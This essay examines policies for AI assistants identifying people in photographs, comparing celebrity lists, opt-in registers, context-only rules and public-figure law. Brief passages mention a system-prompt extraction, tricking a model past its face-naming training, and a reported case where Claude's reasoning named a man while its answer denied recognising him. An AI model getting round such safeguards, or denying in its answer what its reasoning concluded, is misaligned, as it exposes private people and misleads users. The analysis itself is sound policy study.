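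Qwen2.5 7B gave about 176 non-refusals to the 1,000 questions on highly visible people, according to the judge used for this measure. A single disclosure would be nearly 0.6 per cent of those, but the reported disclosure rate is 0.3 per cent, so the published rates may be shares of all questions rather than of non-refusals. If so, part of the gap between 9.10 and 5.34 per cent reflects the higher refusal rate for obscure people.

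The last column of the table is the most relevant to the defence. Shahariar and colleagues drew 100 questions from each group, 53 about names and 47 about dates of birth, and checked the answers by hand. The models got five names and two dates right for the most visible people, two names right for the medium group, and nothing right for the other two groups.

The zero for low-visibility people is weak evidence that models don't know them, because the method would tend to give that result whether or not the models knew anyone. The researchers checked answers by searching the web with the picture, and they had chosen these people because such a search found little or nothing. If a model had named one of them correctly, the researchers would have struggled to confirm it. They acknowledge that they had no true personal details for this group to compare with the answers.

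The two correct names in the medium group are more informative, although the sample is tiny. They are two out of 53, or about 4 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for the globally famous. People in this group resemble the library's television presenter, who is neither a celebrity nor unknown. They were only somewhat better protected by the models' lack of knowledge than celebrities were.

These were also small models, with 32 billion parameters at most, and they often refused or failed even when the face was famous. Gemini did far better on famous faces by Woolf's estimate, though his questions and pictures were different. A model that is much better at recognising celebrities can probably recognise more of the less famous people too. The researchers did not test commercial models such as Gemini 3 Pro, so their results can't show how well known someone must be for Gemini to recognise them.

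### A boundary that moves with each model

Some researchers already use a model's knowledge as the test of fame. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) used a model to screen pictures for a safety benchmark and remove those that clearly showed a private individual's face. The instructions allowed pictures of a well-known public figure "whom you can reasonably recognize or name". The model may therefore reject a picture of a politician it doesn't recognise, but this is a cautious mistake that does little harm. It is more serious if the model recognises a private person and treats that as evidence that she is well known.

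A model's memory of a person depends only loosely on how famous they are, as Alper and colleagues found with image generators. A model may learn more from 40 captioned pictures of a couple that a wedding photographer puts on the web than from a county judge's single official portrait. A definition of "public figure" would include the judge and exclude the couple, but the model might well recognize the couple and not the judge.

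The people who assemble the training data therefore help decide whom the model can name, usually without considering the question. A newer collection of web pages includes people who have recently begun to appear in captioned pictures. A larger model may retain names that a smaller one did not. How often the model refuses can change at the same time, and the results from Shahariar and colleagues show both increases and decreases.

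In the Qwen family, the refusal rate for low-visibility people rose from 36 per cent in Qwen2 7B to 59 per cent in Qwen2.5 7B and 80 per cent in Qwen3 8B. In InternVL, another open-weight family, it fell from 93 per cent in InternVL3 8B to 81 per cent in InternVL3.5 8B. It also fell in the small SmolVLM models, from 79 per cent in SmolVLM 2B to 62 per cent in SmolVLM2 2.2B, while disclosure rose from about 2 to 17 per cent. Much of the additional disclosure was probably invented, since the disclosure rate for generated faces rose just as steeply.

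The researchers suspect that the developers of InternVL and SmolVLM were trying to stop their models from refusing harmless requests. If so, protection for obscure people fell as a side effect of making the models more helpful. A provider that relies on its model being unable to recognize obscure people needs to check for this at every release, because a new model may name people whom an older one couldn't or wouldn't name.

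Woolf also worried that better models with looser refusals might begin to identify people who aren't public, though he ranked the naming of public figures well below the most serious harms from language models. His own portrait has been online under his name for years, and a shortage of captioned copies was probably all that kept Gemini from naming him in 2025. If a later model learns his face, it could name him even if he is no more famous than he was then.

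A provider can also remove the protection without retraining the model, by connecting it to a gallery of named faces. Google's *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* explains that Gemini can use the names that users have given to groups of faces in their own photo libraries. It can then answer questions about a user's aunt even if she appears nowhere in its training data. This does little harm, because the user supplied the name and already knows the aunt. But if the model were connected to a gallery of strangers, or to a search tool that looks up faces on the web, the assistant could name the library's bystander even though the model had never learned his face.

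## The case for naming only people on a fixed list

With a fixed list, people decide in advance whom an assistant may name, and the software can't name anyone else. When an assistant instead names whoever its model recognises, nobody at the company has made that decision. A senator is either on the list or off it, and training a new model doesn't change that. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all sold services that worked this way before assistants could read images, with lists ranging from a few thousand people to about a million.

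### Google's actors and athletes

In late 2018 Google Cloud chose not to sell general-purpose face recognition until it had worked through the technical and policy questions. 9to5Google pointed out in *Google Cloud unveils facial 'Celebrity Recognition' API that follows AI Principles* that Celebrity Recognition, launched in October 2019, was a narrow exception. Google meant it for media companies with large video libraries, which are nearly impossible to search unless someone tags them by hand. It was probably the tool with an opt-out that OpenAI considered copying in 2023.

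The gallery covered thousands of people and used images that Google had licensed. In *Celebrity Recognition now available to approved media & entertainment customers*, Google product managers Barnes and Schwartz (2019) defined a "celebrity" as, among other criteria, an actor or athlete who makes a living mainly by voluntarily appearing on television or in films. Google's terms of service, quoted by VentureBeat at the time, were looser, covering anyone "whose primary profession involves voluntarily being the subject of public media attention". The library's news presenter arguably meets the second definition but not the first. The senator is neither an actor nor an athlete, but she may meet the second definition, depending on whether press attention is part of a senator's profession or a consequence of it.

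Customers could not add anyone to the list, even for private use. This restriction mattered because a customer who can add faces can turn a celebrity tool into one that can identify anyone. Without the restriction, a broadcaster could have added a former employee and searched years of footage for him.

Google also restricted who could use the service. Companies had to apply, and Google's staff checked that each was an established media business, or a partner of one, with an approved use. Approved companies could submit only professionally produced material. For each match, the software returned the person's name, an identifier from Google's database of facts and the position of the face, according to Google Cloud's *Celebrity recognition* documentation. The same page linked to a form for celebrities who wanted to leave the list and another for reporting misuse.

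### What the human rights assessment changed

Several of these limits match the recommendations of BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), a non-profit that Google paid to assess the product before launch. BSR kept editorial control. Its *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019) covers the rules around the tool but not performance data, so it does not show how often the names were right.

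BSR asked for a narrow definition of celebrity, covering only people who actively and deliberately sought a role in public life. Google responded with wording that covered people whose profession involves media attention. BSR also asked for an opt-out and a process for vetting customers, and Google agreed to both. A team from several parts of the company was to oversee the vetting.

BSR recommended special contract terms limiting the content customers could analyse and covering copyright, hate speech, child rights, surveillance and censorship. Google planned to put the content limit in special terms and to rely partly on its existing acceptable use policies for the rest. BSR also recommended regular reviews with customers and training in responsible use, because Google could see little of what customers did with the tool. The published summary records no commitment from Google on either.

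BSR tied the narrow definition to informed consent, but choosing to act in films is different from agreeing to have one's face in a searchable gallery. The licence for a photograph usually comes from the copyright owner, who is often not the person in it. BSR itself acknowledged that there is no agreed definition of a celebrity, that a list might include children, and that a company may struggle to track who consented to what.

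It also warned that once government officials know a media company can find every appearance of a particular person, they may demand that the company remove footage of a politically active actor or hand over evidence of where he has been. This risk grows with the political importance of the people on the list, which is one reason for a company to leave politicians out.

Finally, BSR rated mainstream film as potentially much less risky than news, users' own pictures or closed-circuit television. Google could act on that by accepting only professional content, but an assistant that answers questions about people's snapshots works mostly with riskier material.

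### A shutdown without an explanation

Google deprecated the feature for still images on 16 September 2024 and set its shutdown for 16 September 2025. Google Cloud gave no reason in the deprecation notice and suggested no replacement, although it suggested one for a text-reading product that it retired on the same dates. Google Cloud's *Vision release notes* have no entry on the closure. The company may have found few customers willing to go through the vetting, or expected general models to do the job, but both explanations are guesses, so the closure is poor evidence that curated lists fail.

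The video version closed on the same schedule. A year later, on 14 September 2026, Google deprecated the entire video-analysis service that had contained it and advised remaining customers to move to Gemini, according to Google Cloud's *Video Intelligence API Deprecations*. Gemini readily named famous people in Woolf's test, so a studio that once got actors' names from the list may well get them from Gemini instead. Those names would come from the model's memory, which has no gallery entry that an actor could have deleted.

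### Amazon names as many people as it can

Amazon took nearly the opposite approach. In June 2017, its image-analysis service, Rekognition, began recognizing celebrities from a list of hundreds of thousands of people in politics, sport, entertainment, business and media. Barr, in *Amazon Rekognition Update*, described the list as global and frequently updated. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the division that sells Rekognition, now puts the number at well over a hundred thousand, so it is unclear whether the list has shrunk.

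AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* state that the aim is to include as many celebrities as possible, guided by what customers need. Amazon seems to have included celebrities unless it had a reason not to, whereas Google wanted a reason to add each person. A celebrity who objects can email customer support to ask for removal. In 2019 Amazon told customers to use the function only where they expected a known celebrity to appear, but VentureBeat noted that Amazon did not review customers first.

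For the library photograph, Amazon's software might return the senator's name, an identifier, a confidence score, her recorded gender and perhaps a link to more information. It would not name the bystander, but it would still describe him. According to AWS's *recognize_celebrities* documentation, the software returns each unrecognised face's position and pose, whether it is smiling and which emotions it appears to express. AWS cautions that these apparent emotions are no guide to what the person feels. A list limits only whom the software names, so a provider that wants to protect unlisted people has to decide separately what else the software may report about them.

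Amazon Rekognition's celebrity tool has given wrong matches high confidence scores. In 2018, BuzzFeed News reporters ran 507 photographs from the FBI's historical Most Wanted list through it. The tool gave 17 of the suspects the names of celebrities with 95 to 100 per cent confidence, according to *We Tested The FBI's Most Wanted List On Amazon's Celebrity Recognition Tool*. One suspected murderer was identified as the television painter Bob Ross at 97 per cent, the same score Amazon's launch example had shown for a correct match of its founder, Jeff Bezos.

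Amazon called the test silly. It said it had tuned the function to return lookalikes, so that a customer could find Johnny Depp in heavy make-up as a pirate, and that its customers wanted more matches even if more of them were false. That setting is sensible for a film archive, where somebody will look through the results. But Amazon's documentation had not made the difference between the two functions clear, and the company revised it after the reporters got in touch.

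AWS's *Celebrity recognition compared to face search* now presents the celebrity function as a way to narrow a large collection to a small set of pictures, and recommends that people check that set when accuracy matters. It also warns against any use that could harm civil liberties. Customers who want to find someone who isn't famous can build their own gallery with Rekognition's face search, for which AWS recommends a 99 per cent threshold in public-safety work. The fixed list therefore saved Amazon customers the work of collecting famous faces but never limited whom they could identify.

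Amazon still sells Rekognition's celebrity recognition feature. It closed two other Rekognition features to new customers in April 2026, but AWS's *Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes* states that the rest of the service is unaffected.

### Microsoft's million faces

Microsoft had the longest list, with about a million faces. It drew them from sources that customers often asked for, including the film database IMDb, Wikipedia and the most influential users of LinkedIn, the professional network that Microsoft owns. In a blog post about the expanded list, Microsoft told readers that they might be on it, which suggests that people had no easy way to find out. LinkedIn influencers have sought an audience, but many would be surprised to learn that video software could name them.

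In 2019 any customer could use the model. Microsoft also let customers of Video Indexer, its video-analysis product, train models to recognise people from their own organisations.

This changed in June 2022, when Microsoft began requiring customers to apply for access to its face recognition services, as part of a wider revision of its rules on responsible AI. Existing customers had to get approval by 30 June 2023 or lose access. In the same announcement, Microsoft withdrew general access to software that guessed emotion, gender and age from faces, partly because experts do not agree on what an emotion is. The celebrity model is now open only to companies that work directly with a Microsoft account team, and only for uses they have registered. Microsoft also bars the use of its face recognition by or for US police departments.

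Microsoft thus ended up with the same kind of control over customers as Google, but a far less selective list. It will retire the image service that contains the celebrity model on 25 September 2028, and its migration guide lists no replacement for that model. For some other image tasks, Microsoft recommends SigLIP, a general CLIP-style image-and-text model with no list of approved people.

| | Google | Amazon | Microsoft |
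|---|---|---|---|
| People on the list | Thousands | Well over 100,000 | About 1 million |
| Main criterion | Actors and athletes who choose to appear on screen | Fame or prominence in any of several fields, including politics | Presence in IMDb, Wikipedia or among top LinkedIn influencers |
| Customers | Approved media companies | No prior review, as of 2019 | Approved customers since 2022 |
| Can customers add people? | No | Yes, through a separate face search | Yes, in Video Indexer |
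| Status in December 2026 | Closed in 2025 | On sale | By application; image service ends in 2028 |

The length of a list also affects how often a stranger gets a famous name. Suppose that the software wrongly accepts one comparison in a million, and treat the comparisons as independent. With N people on the list, the chance that an unlisted person matches at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N

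The chance of falsely matching a stranger to someone on the list is then about 0.5 per cent for a list of 5,000, nearly 10 per cent for 100,000 and 63 per cent for a million. Real comparisons are not independent, and the operator of a long list would set a stricter threshold, which would miss more celebrities. Still, each additional name makes a false match slightly more likely, so a short list is safer for people who aren't on it as well as for people who don't want to be listed.

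### Letting people enrol themselves

An opt-in register avoids the consent problem that BSR raised, since it contains only people who asked to be there. The clearest example is YouTube's likeness detection, which looks for AI-generated videos of people who have enrolled. To enroll, a person verifies their identity with a government ID and records a video of their face. The software then scans uploads for matches and alerts the person if it finds any, according to Biometric Update's *YouTube offers its biometric deepfake detection tool to celebrities*.

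YouTube offered the tool to video creators in 2025, then to a pilot group of officials, political candidates and journalists in March 2026, and later to celebrities through their talent agencies. According to ETV Bharat's *Protection Against Deepfake* (2026), the company uses enrolment data only to verify identity and run the tool, and does not train Google's generative models on it. YouTube reviews each removal request and leaves parody and satire up, so a match does not guarantee removal.

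In September, YouTube added voice matching to its likeness detection tool to make matches more accurate (Macdonald, 2026, *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*). Enrolled people can now have matching videos blocked. *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (Rijo, 2026) describes the procedure for uploaders who think a block is mistaken. TikTok began testing a similar tool in July.

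Meta's register is much larger and seems to depend more on the company's own choices. Its face checks for scam advertisements started in October 2024, and in Europe the following March. By February 2026 they covered more than 500,000 celebrities and public figures, according to a Meta statement quoted in The Hacker News' *Meta Files Lawsuits Against Brazil, China, Vietnam Advertisers Over Celeb-Bait Scams* (2026). Meta described the checks as protection for celebrities whose images scammers use repeatedly, so somebody at Meta has to judge who is enough of a target to be included.

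Enrolling half a million faces has not ended scam advertisements that use public figures. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta does too little against scam advertisements, and cited examples with faked or altered footage of public figures, according to Xcelcor's *What did the EU find about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram?* (2026). Meta can still contest the finding, which concerns the company's defences as a whole. The face checks may have stopped many advertisements that would otherwise have run.

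Such registers show that prominent people will enrol their faces when they benefit. But an assistant would be asking for a different kind of consent, because it would identify them to strangers. The senator might gladly let YouTube tell her where her face has turned up and still refuse to let an assistant name her.

If an assistant did ask people to opt in, the politicians most eager to appear in flattering pictures would sign up, and one who expected to be photographed at a lobbyist's party could decline. Opt-in suits actors and athletes, whose faces are part of their work, but it would also let people in power refuse to be named, and they are the people the public has most reason to watch. A provider that used opt-in would also need identity checks as strict as YouTube's, or a man could enrol his former partner's photograph and have the assistant identify her.

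### What an assistant could borrow

The most useful feature of a fixed list is that people can check it. A reviewer could check 5,000 names in a few days for children, people with no public role and people who had asked to be removed. Testing is also easier than under a fame exemption, because any volunteer who isn't on the list can serve as the private individual, and the only possible error is matching them to someone who is on it. However, outsiders can audit the list only if the provider publishes it or at least lets people ask whether they are on it.

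Google's criteria would suit an assistant badly. If a film star and the senator shared the lectern at the library, software with Google's list could name the star but not the senator, who votes on laws. This is a fault in the criteria, and Amazon's list shows that a provider can include politicians. Office-holders are among the easiest people to list, because legislatures publish their membership and nobody has to judge how famous anyone is. The local presenter is harder to list. Microsoft warns that its finite list may miss regional celebrities, and a provider that tried to include every town's newsreader would soon have a list as long as Microsoft's.

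Any list goes out of date. About a third of US Senate seats come up for election every two years, and an athlete can become famous in an afternoon. Adding a newcomer to a gallery takes a few pictures and no retraining, so a provider can keep up if it pays people to do the work. Deciding when to remove someone takes more judgment. A senator who lost her seat last month still has a record that voters care about, but after twenty years of private life she has a fair claim to be left alone.

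The restrictions on customers and content are much harder to transfer. Google could vet a few media companies, but no provider can interview everyone who uses a chatbot. Professional footage also made matches more reliable, because famous people often appear in it. If software using the same list of 5,000 recognised every listed person and had a 0.5 per cent chance of falsely matching each unlisted face, it would give 5,000 right names and about 25 wrong ones for 10,000 faces from films, half of them belonging to listed actors. For 10,000 faces from holiday snapshots, of which perhaps only one in a thousand belongs to a listed person, it would give ten right names and about 50 wrong ones.

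An assistant with a list would therefore need a stricter matching threshold than a film archive, and would miss more of the people it is supposed to name. It could also use the setting as evidence, for example by requiring a closer match for a photo taken on a beach than for one taken in a parliamentary chamber.

The largest difference is that the old services could recognize only faces their makers had enrolled or trained them on, whereas a vision-language model has already learned names from the web. Those names were never entries on a list, so adding or editing one does not remove them. Microsoft's documentation describes both kinds of system, one with a celebrity list and one that searches pictures by description. Microsoft warns that the model behind the search tool may link private citizens' names with images of celebrities.

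One way to combine the two is to let the model guess and then delete any name that isn't on the list. This would stop the model from naming a private person whose face it had memorised, but it could still call the library's bystander by the name of an actor he resembles, since the actor's name is on the list. A user could also get round the filter by asking a question whose answer implies the name.

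The other way is to train the model never to name anyone from memory and to give it a separate matching tool. The tool would compare faces with the gallery and pass the model a name only when it found a match, much as Li and Shi's system does for people whom a user has introduced. This is the sounder design because somebody can inspect or delete the gallery entry for each permitted name. But it still depends on the model refusing to name anyone from memory. If a user tricks the model into ignoring that training, it can name anyone it remembers, including people who have opted out of the list.

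## The case for naming from captions and context but not from faces

Another rule lets the assistant identify someone from a name badge, a caption, the number on a footballer's shirt or the user's word, but not from their face. Unlike a fame exemption or a fixed list, it depends on where the name comes from rather than who is in the photo. At the library opening, the assistant would name the little-known man with the badge and might leave the senator unnamed.

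Supporters of the rule care more about what people have chosen to disclose than about how famous they are, so they accept that a model may name a stranger from his badge but not a celebrity from her face alone. A man who pins on a badge wants those around him to know his name. He can take the badge off when he leaves, but a stranger could still photograph his face on the train home. The user can also check a name that comes from a badge by looking at the badge, whereas nobody can inspect a model's memory of a face. Because the rule treats everyone the same, the provider never has to define a public figure.

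### Face blindness as an instruction

Anthropic put a version of this rule into its system prompts, the instructions that its apps give Claude at the start of every conversation. The prompt for Claude Sonnet 3.5 dated 12 July 2024, published in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, told the model to respond "as if it is completely face blind". If a picture contained a face, Claude was not to name anyone in it, imply that it recognised them or mention details it could know only by recognising them. It could ask the user who the person was and then discuss whoever the user named, but without confirming that the picture showed them. Anthropic kept this wording in the September, October and November versions.

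A user who wrote "This is my senator, what has she done for libraries?" could get an answer about the senator. If the woman in the picture was a television presenter, Claude could not use her face to correct the mistake, because a denial relies on the face as much as a confirmation does.

The instruction is ambiguous about badges. Read literally, it forbids naming anyone when a face is visible, even someone wearing a name badge. But Claude is also supposed to reply as someone unable to recognise people would, and that person could still read the badge. Face-blind people often rely on clothes, hair and voices to identify others. The most useful part of the instruction is the test of whether Claude could know something only by recognising the person. Claude can read the name on the badge without recognising anyone, but it would have to recognise the senator to bring up the senator's voting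 record.

Anthropic lists a stricter version under Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller model. It explicitly applies the face blindness to celebrities, business people and politicians, and gives occupation and accomplishments as examples of what to withhold. Anthropic dates this text October 2024, but it mentions Claude Sonnet 3.7, so it is probably from February 2025 or later. Neither Sonnet 3.7's prompt of 24 February 2025 nor Sonnet 4's in May had an instruction about faces.

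In July 2025, the Claude app declined to name Obama in a photo. Woolf checked the app's published prompt and found nothing specifically about privacy. Claude Sonnet 4 also declined when he used it through the developer API, where Anthropic's published prompts do not apply. Willison (2024), a programmer who follows these prompts, had wondered whether models might be more capable with faces through the API. Woolf's results suggest that by 2025 the refusal came mainly from training.

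The prompt in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, does not mention faces either, but it says Claude should not use a name the user has not given, even one it could infer from an email address or username, because it cannot verify who someone is. This rule appears among instructions on uncertain facts and may be meant mainly to stop Claude guessing its users' names. Applied to photographs, it would be stricter about context than the face-blind test, since it would exclude a name worked out from a shirt number. Unlike the 2024 text, the prompt also gives a reason for its rule, which is the risk of error.

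Claude receives more than the published prompt. The prompt mentions an "image_reminder" that Anthropic may send during a conversation, but omits its text. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked the model about a tool missing from the published prompt, and it described further blocks of instructions that Anthropic leaves out. A model can be wrong about its own instructions, but the unexplained reminder is reason enough not to infer much from the absence of a face rule from the published prompt. Anthropic's developer guide rules out naming people in images and makes no exception for badges or captions. Outsiders would have to test Claude to learn whether it may read out a badge or caption.

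### Lincoln's words and a celebrity's voice

OpenAI has drawn the line more clearly for sound. Its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) explains that the company trained GPT-4o, which can listen to speech, to refuse to identify anyone from their voice. The model may still answer if the speaker's words explicitly identify them. If somebody recites "four score and seven years ago", it should name Abraham Lincoln, but if a celebrity says an ordinary sentence, it should refuse. The restriction covers public figures because OpenAI saw a privacy risk in obscure recordings of them as well as in recordings of private individuals.

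In the Lincoln example, the model names the author of the words, not the speaker. Lincoln died before anyone could record a voice and play it back, and the person reciting may be a schoolchild. The nearest equivalent in pictures is a famous photograph. An assistant might identify an image as the well-known photograph of a particular president taking the oath, but decline to name the same man in a new snapshot. A speaker who introduces herself by name is equivalent to the man with the badge.

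OpenAI found that the released model behaved correctly in 98 per cent of cases where it should refuse, up from 83 per cent for an early version. It also behaved correctly in 83 per cent of cases where it should answer, up from 70 per cent. The model still failed on about one permitted request in six, and OpenAI acknowledged that it might wrongly refuse to say who was behind a famous quotation. Photographs would probably cause similar errors, and a model trained to ignore faces might also refuse to read some badges.

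OpenAI gave at least one product a different rule for pictures. In January 2025 the researcher Johann Rehberger extracted the system prompt of Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser on the user's behalf. *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) quotes its section on images. Operator was to ignore names in image descriptions "because you can't tell", and to say it didn't know who someone was even if it recognised them. Yet it could transcribe identity cards, so it could copy the name printed beside a face on a driving licence but not rely on the caption under a news photograph. One possible reason is that captions can be wrong, and an assistant that repeats one may seem to confirm it.

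### Four people, cue by cue

The badge in the library photograph is the easiest cue to use. The assistant can say what name is on the man's badge, which is more accurate than saying who he is, since people sometimes wear each other's badges.

The state seal on the senator's lectern identifies the state but not her office, since a governor or an attorney general might use the same lectern. If a banner shows the library's name and the date, the assistant might find an announcement of the event that lists the speakers. If only one of them is a woman, the assistant could name the senator without using her face, though a late change to the programme would make that name wrong.

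Suppose the presenter is holding a microphone with her station's logo. The station's website lists four women among its presenters. To tell which one she is, the assistant would have to compare her face with their portraits, which the rule forbids, so it can name the station but not the presenter.

The original picture contains no contextual clue to the bystander's identity. But suppose he is still wearing his race number from a charity run. Many organisers publish results that list each runner's number and name. A footballer's shirt works the same way, because the number, team and season together identify one player. If the rule allows naming people from numbered shirts regardless of who is wearing them, the assistant can name the bystander, whom a fame exemption would have protected.

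### When context exposes a private person

Current models are good at inferring things from this kind of detail. *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier work in which leading vision-language models inferred private attributes with 76.4 per cent accuracy from pictures that showed no people. In another test it cites, OpenAI's o3 placed users' pictures in the right metropolitan area 99 per cent of the time, using clues such as street layouts and building styles. Neither test required the models to name anyone, but a stranger who learns where somebody lives can often find out their name too.

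*MultiPriv* (2025) assessed more than 50 models on nine tasks and found that reasoning contributed more to the privacy risk than perception alone. The danger comes from linking details in several pictures into a profile of one person. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) likewise describes how harmless-looking signals add up. A ban on using faces removes one clue, often the strongest, but doesn't stop a model from linking the others.

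The rule also fits awkwardly with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Nissenbaum set out in 2004. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (2026) explains that under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on its setting, and no type of information is private everywhere. That gives little support to a rule that allows all contextual cues. A woman who wears a name badge at a conference intends the other delegates to read it. If she forgets to take it off and a man photographs her on the train, he can learn her name from it too, which she didn't intend.

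A supporter could amend the rule so that the assistant uses a cue only when the wearer meant it for people like the user. That would protect the woman on the train, but the assistant would have to judge the setting and the user's purpose from one picture and a short question, which is at least as hard as judging fame.

### Between the face and the jacket

Photos contain cues to identity other than faces and labels. According to *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning*, software can recognise the same person in different pictures by their clothing, walk and belongings, and some methods that use body pose work even after a change of clothes. A singer may be better known for one costume than for her face, and a model can learn to connect that costume with her name from captioned pictures, the same way it learns her face.

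Both main arguments for the rule allow an assistant to name someone from a badge, but they can lead to different rules for other cues. If the problem with faces is that people cannot leave them at home, the assistant should not name people from tattoos or a distinctive walk either, but it may use a famous jacket. If the problem is that nobody can check a model's memory, the assistant should not use the jacket, because it recognises both the jacket and the face from memory. A provider has to decide which argument it accepts before it can set a rule for cues like the jacket.

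Even with a clear instruction, it would be hard to show that the model had complied. In a case that a user reported in 2026, Claude guessed in its visible reasoning that a man was a particular technology executive, but denied in its answer that it could identify him. Such reasoning may mention a jacket, but a model that had recognised the face could give the same explanation, and its written reasoning is not a dependable record of how it reached the name. Bao and colleagues' experiment with replaced faces helps only partly, because it does not show whether a model ignores the real face when it is present.

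Inference from context can also be wrong, as it was when Llama and Mistral were given the film poster in Woolf's test. Claude would not identify the actors from "their appearance alone", so the user did not get four of the names, but Claude avoided the other models' mistake.

An assistant with web search may be able to find a name without inferring it. If it searches for the words on the library's banner, it may find a newspaper photograph of the same event whose caption names the senator and the presenter. The rule allows captions, so the assistant could then give the name it had withheld. Journalists and investigators often work from context like this, and a provider that blocked such searches would be restricting the purposes for which people can search, which goes well beyond a rule about faces.

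The provider could make the rule easier to enforce by having the model answer any question about a person's identity from a copy of the picture with the faces blurred, and use the original only for description. No name could then come from a face, and the description would still include expressions. But the blurred copy would still show identifying details such as tattoos, a race number or a famous jacket.

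The other measure allows only names that appear as legible text in the picture or in the user's message. This is close to OpenAI's condition that a speaker's words must explicitly identify them. A program could check most answers by comparing their names with the text in the image and the conversation. The assistant would still read the badge aloud, on the train as well as at the library, but it would not look up the bystander's race number. It also would not name the senator unless her name appeared in a caption, even if many people at the library knew who she was.

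## Who counts as a public figure

An assistant that names famous people from their faces needs a definition of fame, as does anyone compiling a list of famous people, but an assistant that ignores faces does not. Fame is hard to define because it comes in degrees and depends on place, time and subject. Shoppers may greet a local news presenter within thirty miles of her studio but not recognize her farther away. A chess grandmaster may sign autographs at a tournament and go unnoticed on the train home. A health minister from the 1990s may have been on television every night for two years and never since.

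Newspaper editors have dealt with this problem for longer than software companies. In *Human dignity, ethics and five shades of fame*, the Guardian's readers' editor, Chadwick, sorted famous people into five categories. Royals are one category, because palaces market their lives to the public from birth, and they can expect exposure at moments that other famous people could keep private. Chadwick conceded that the categories are rarely neat, but he thought editors' decisions would be more legitimate if they tried to use them and were willing to explain themselves afterwards.

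### Counting fame

Researchers usually use a numerical measure of visibility instead. PRIVQA, a test of text models, used Wikipedia page views. Shahariar and colleagues later ranked 100 people by the number of Google results for their names. They preferred this measure because it shows how easily someone can be found online, but acknowledged that the counts are noisy. Half of the people came from CelebA, a research collection of celebrity faces, and 13 of those 50 ranked in the less visible half. Even a collection of celebrities therefore includes people most users would not recognise.

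A search count also includes results for everyone with the same name, so a town councillor who shares her name with a footballer will seem far more famous than she is.

In 2016, Microsoft researchers released MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset of celebrity faces picked by software, so that others could train face recognition systems. They started with a list of a million people from Freebase, a public database of facts, and gathered about ten million web pictures of the 100,000 who appeared most often online. Adam Harvey, an artist who investigates face datasets, later found that the "celebrities" included journalists, activists and academics, among them Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, and the security reporter Kim Zetter. Microsoft had not asked for their consent.

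Microsoft withdrew the dataset in 2019. It told the Financial Times that the site was for academic use and that the employee who ran it had left the company. By then other laboratories had copies, and researchers went on using them.

Some of these people are public figures in their own fields, and Zuboff is arguably one well beyond hers. But many just had jobs that put their portraits on university and conference websites. Any definition of fame based on web presence will tend to include such people, because teachers, estate agents and researchers can hardly work today without a picture online.

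### The American categories

American courts have spent decades defining public figures, but they did so for libel cases. In March 1960 a civil rights committee ran a full-page advertisement in the New York Times that described a "wave of terror" by local officials, according to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *The New York Times v. Sullivan*. L. B. Sullivan, a city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, sued over errors in the advertisement, although it did not name him.

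Sullivan lost his libel suit against the *New York Times* in 1964. The Supreme Court Historical Society's *New York Times Company v. Sullivan (1964)* describes the rule the justices unanimously adopted. A public official cannot win damages for a false statement about his official conduct unless he proves "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Court soon extended the rule to public figures outside government.

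The categories lawyers now use come from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974). Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, represented the family of a youth shot dead by a policeman. A magazine called Gertz a Leninist, implied that he had a criminal record and printed his photograph above a hostile caption. A jury awarded him $50,000, but the lower courts took the award away because the article concerned a public issue. The Supreme Court held that the decision should depend instead on whether Gertz himself was a public person.

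Public officials hold government office. All-purpose public figures are so famous or powerful that they count as public figures in every context. Limited-purpose public figures have joined a particular controversy, usually to influence its outcome, and count as public figures only on that subject. The Court accepted that someone might become a public figure through no action of their own, but expected such involuntary public figures to be "exceedingly rare".

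Gertz was none of these. He had published books and been an officer of civic groups, which made him well known "in some circles", but none of the prospective jurors had heard of him. The appeal court had reviewed much the same career and doubted that he was a private person. Whether prospective jurors have heard of someone is a fairly sensible measure of local fame. By that measure, the library's presenter might be a public figure if the case were tried in her own town, but not if it were tried two counties away.

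The Court gave two reasons for treating public people differently. They can usually answer a false story, because reporters will listen to them, and most of them chose a role that invites scrutiny. The choice of role applies well to photographs, since the senator, unlike the bystander, stood for election. The chance to reply is a much weaker reason here, because the senator will probably never learn that an assistant gave a user the wrong name for her in a private conversation.

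The categories also determine how much a plaintiff must prove after somebody publishes a falsehood, which is a different question from the one an assistant faces. Gertz's status as a private individual gave him no right to stay unnamed, and the magazine could have printed his photograph with an accurate caption. A provider that borrows the American definition therefore borrows a rule about who bears the loss from mistakes. That rule is relevant when an assistant gives a wrong name, but it offers little guidance on whether to give a correct one.

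The provider may still want to copy the Court's method. The justices chose broad categories because weighing every case separately would have made results unpredictable. They also refused to make judges decide which publications were of public interest, and an assistant is in a much worse position than a judge to make such decisions.

### The European balancing test

Tabloids photographed Princess Caroline of Monaco in the street, in a restaurant and on a public beach. German courts held that she had to put up with most of the pictures because she was a figure of contemporary society "par excellence". The European Court of Human Rights disagreed in 2004. According to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Balancing Privacy and Public Interest on the Slopes of St. Moritz*, the court found that the German courts' way of grading people by fame did not protect her private life effectively and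 that the pictures added nothing to a debate of general interest.

Princess Caroline of Monaco lost *Von Hannover v Germany* (2012) in the European Court of Human Rights. The case concerned a photo of her and her husband walking on a skiing holiday. The accompanying article discussed her father's illness and how the family was supporting him, which the judges accepted as a matter of general interest. She had won an earlier case in the same court, also as a celebrity with no public office, and the results differed mainly because of the article.

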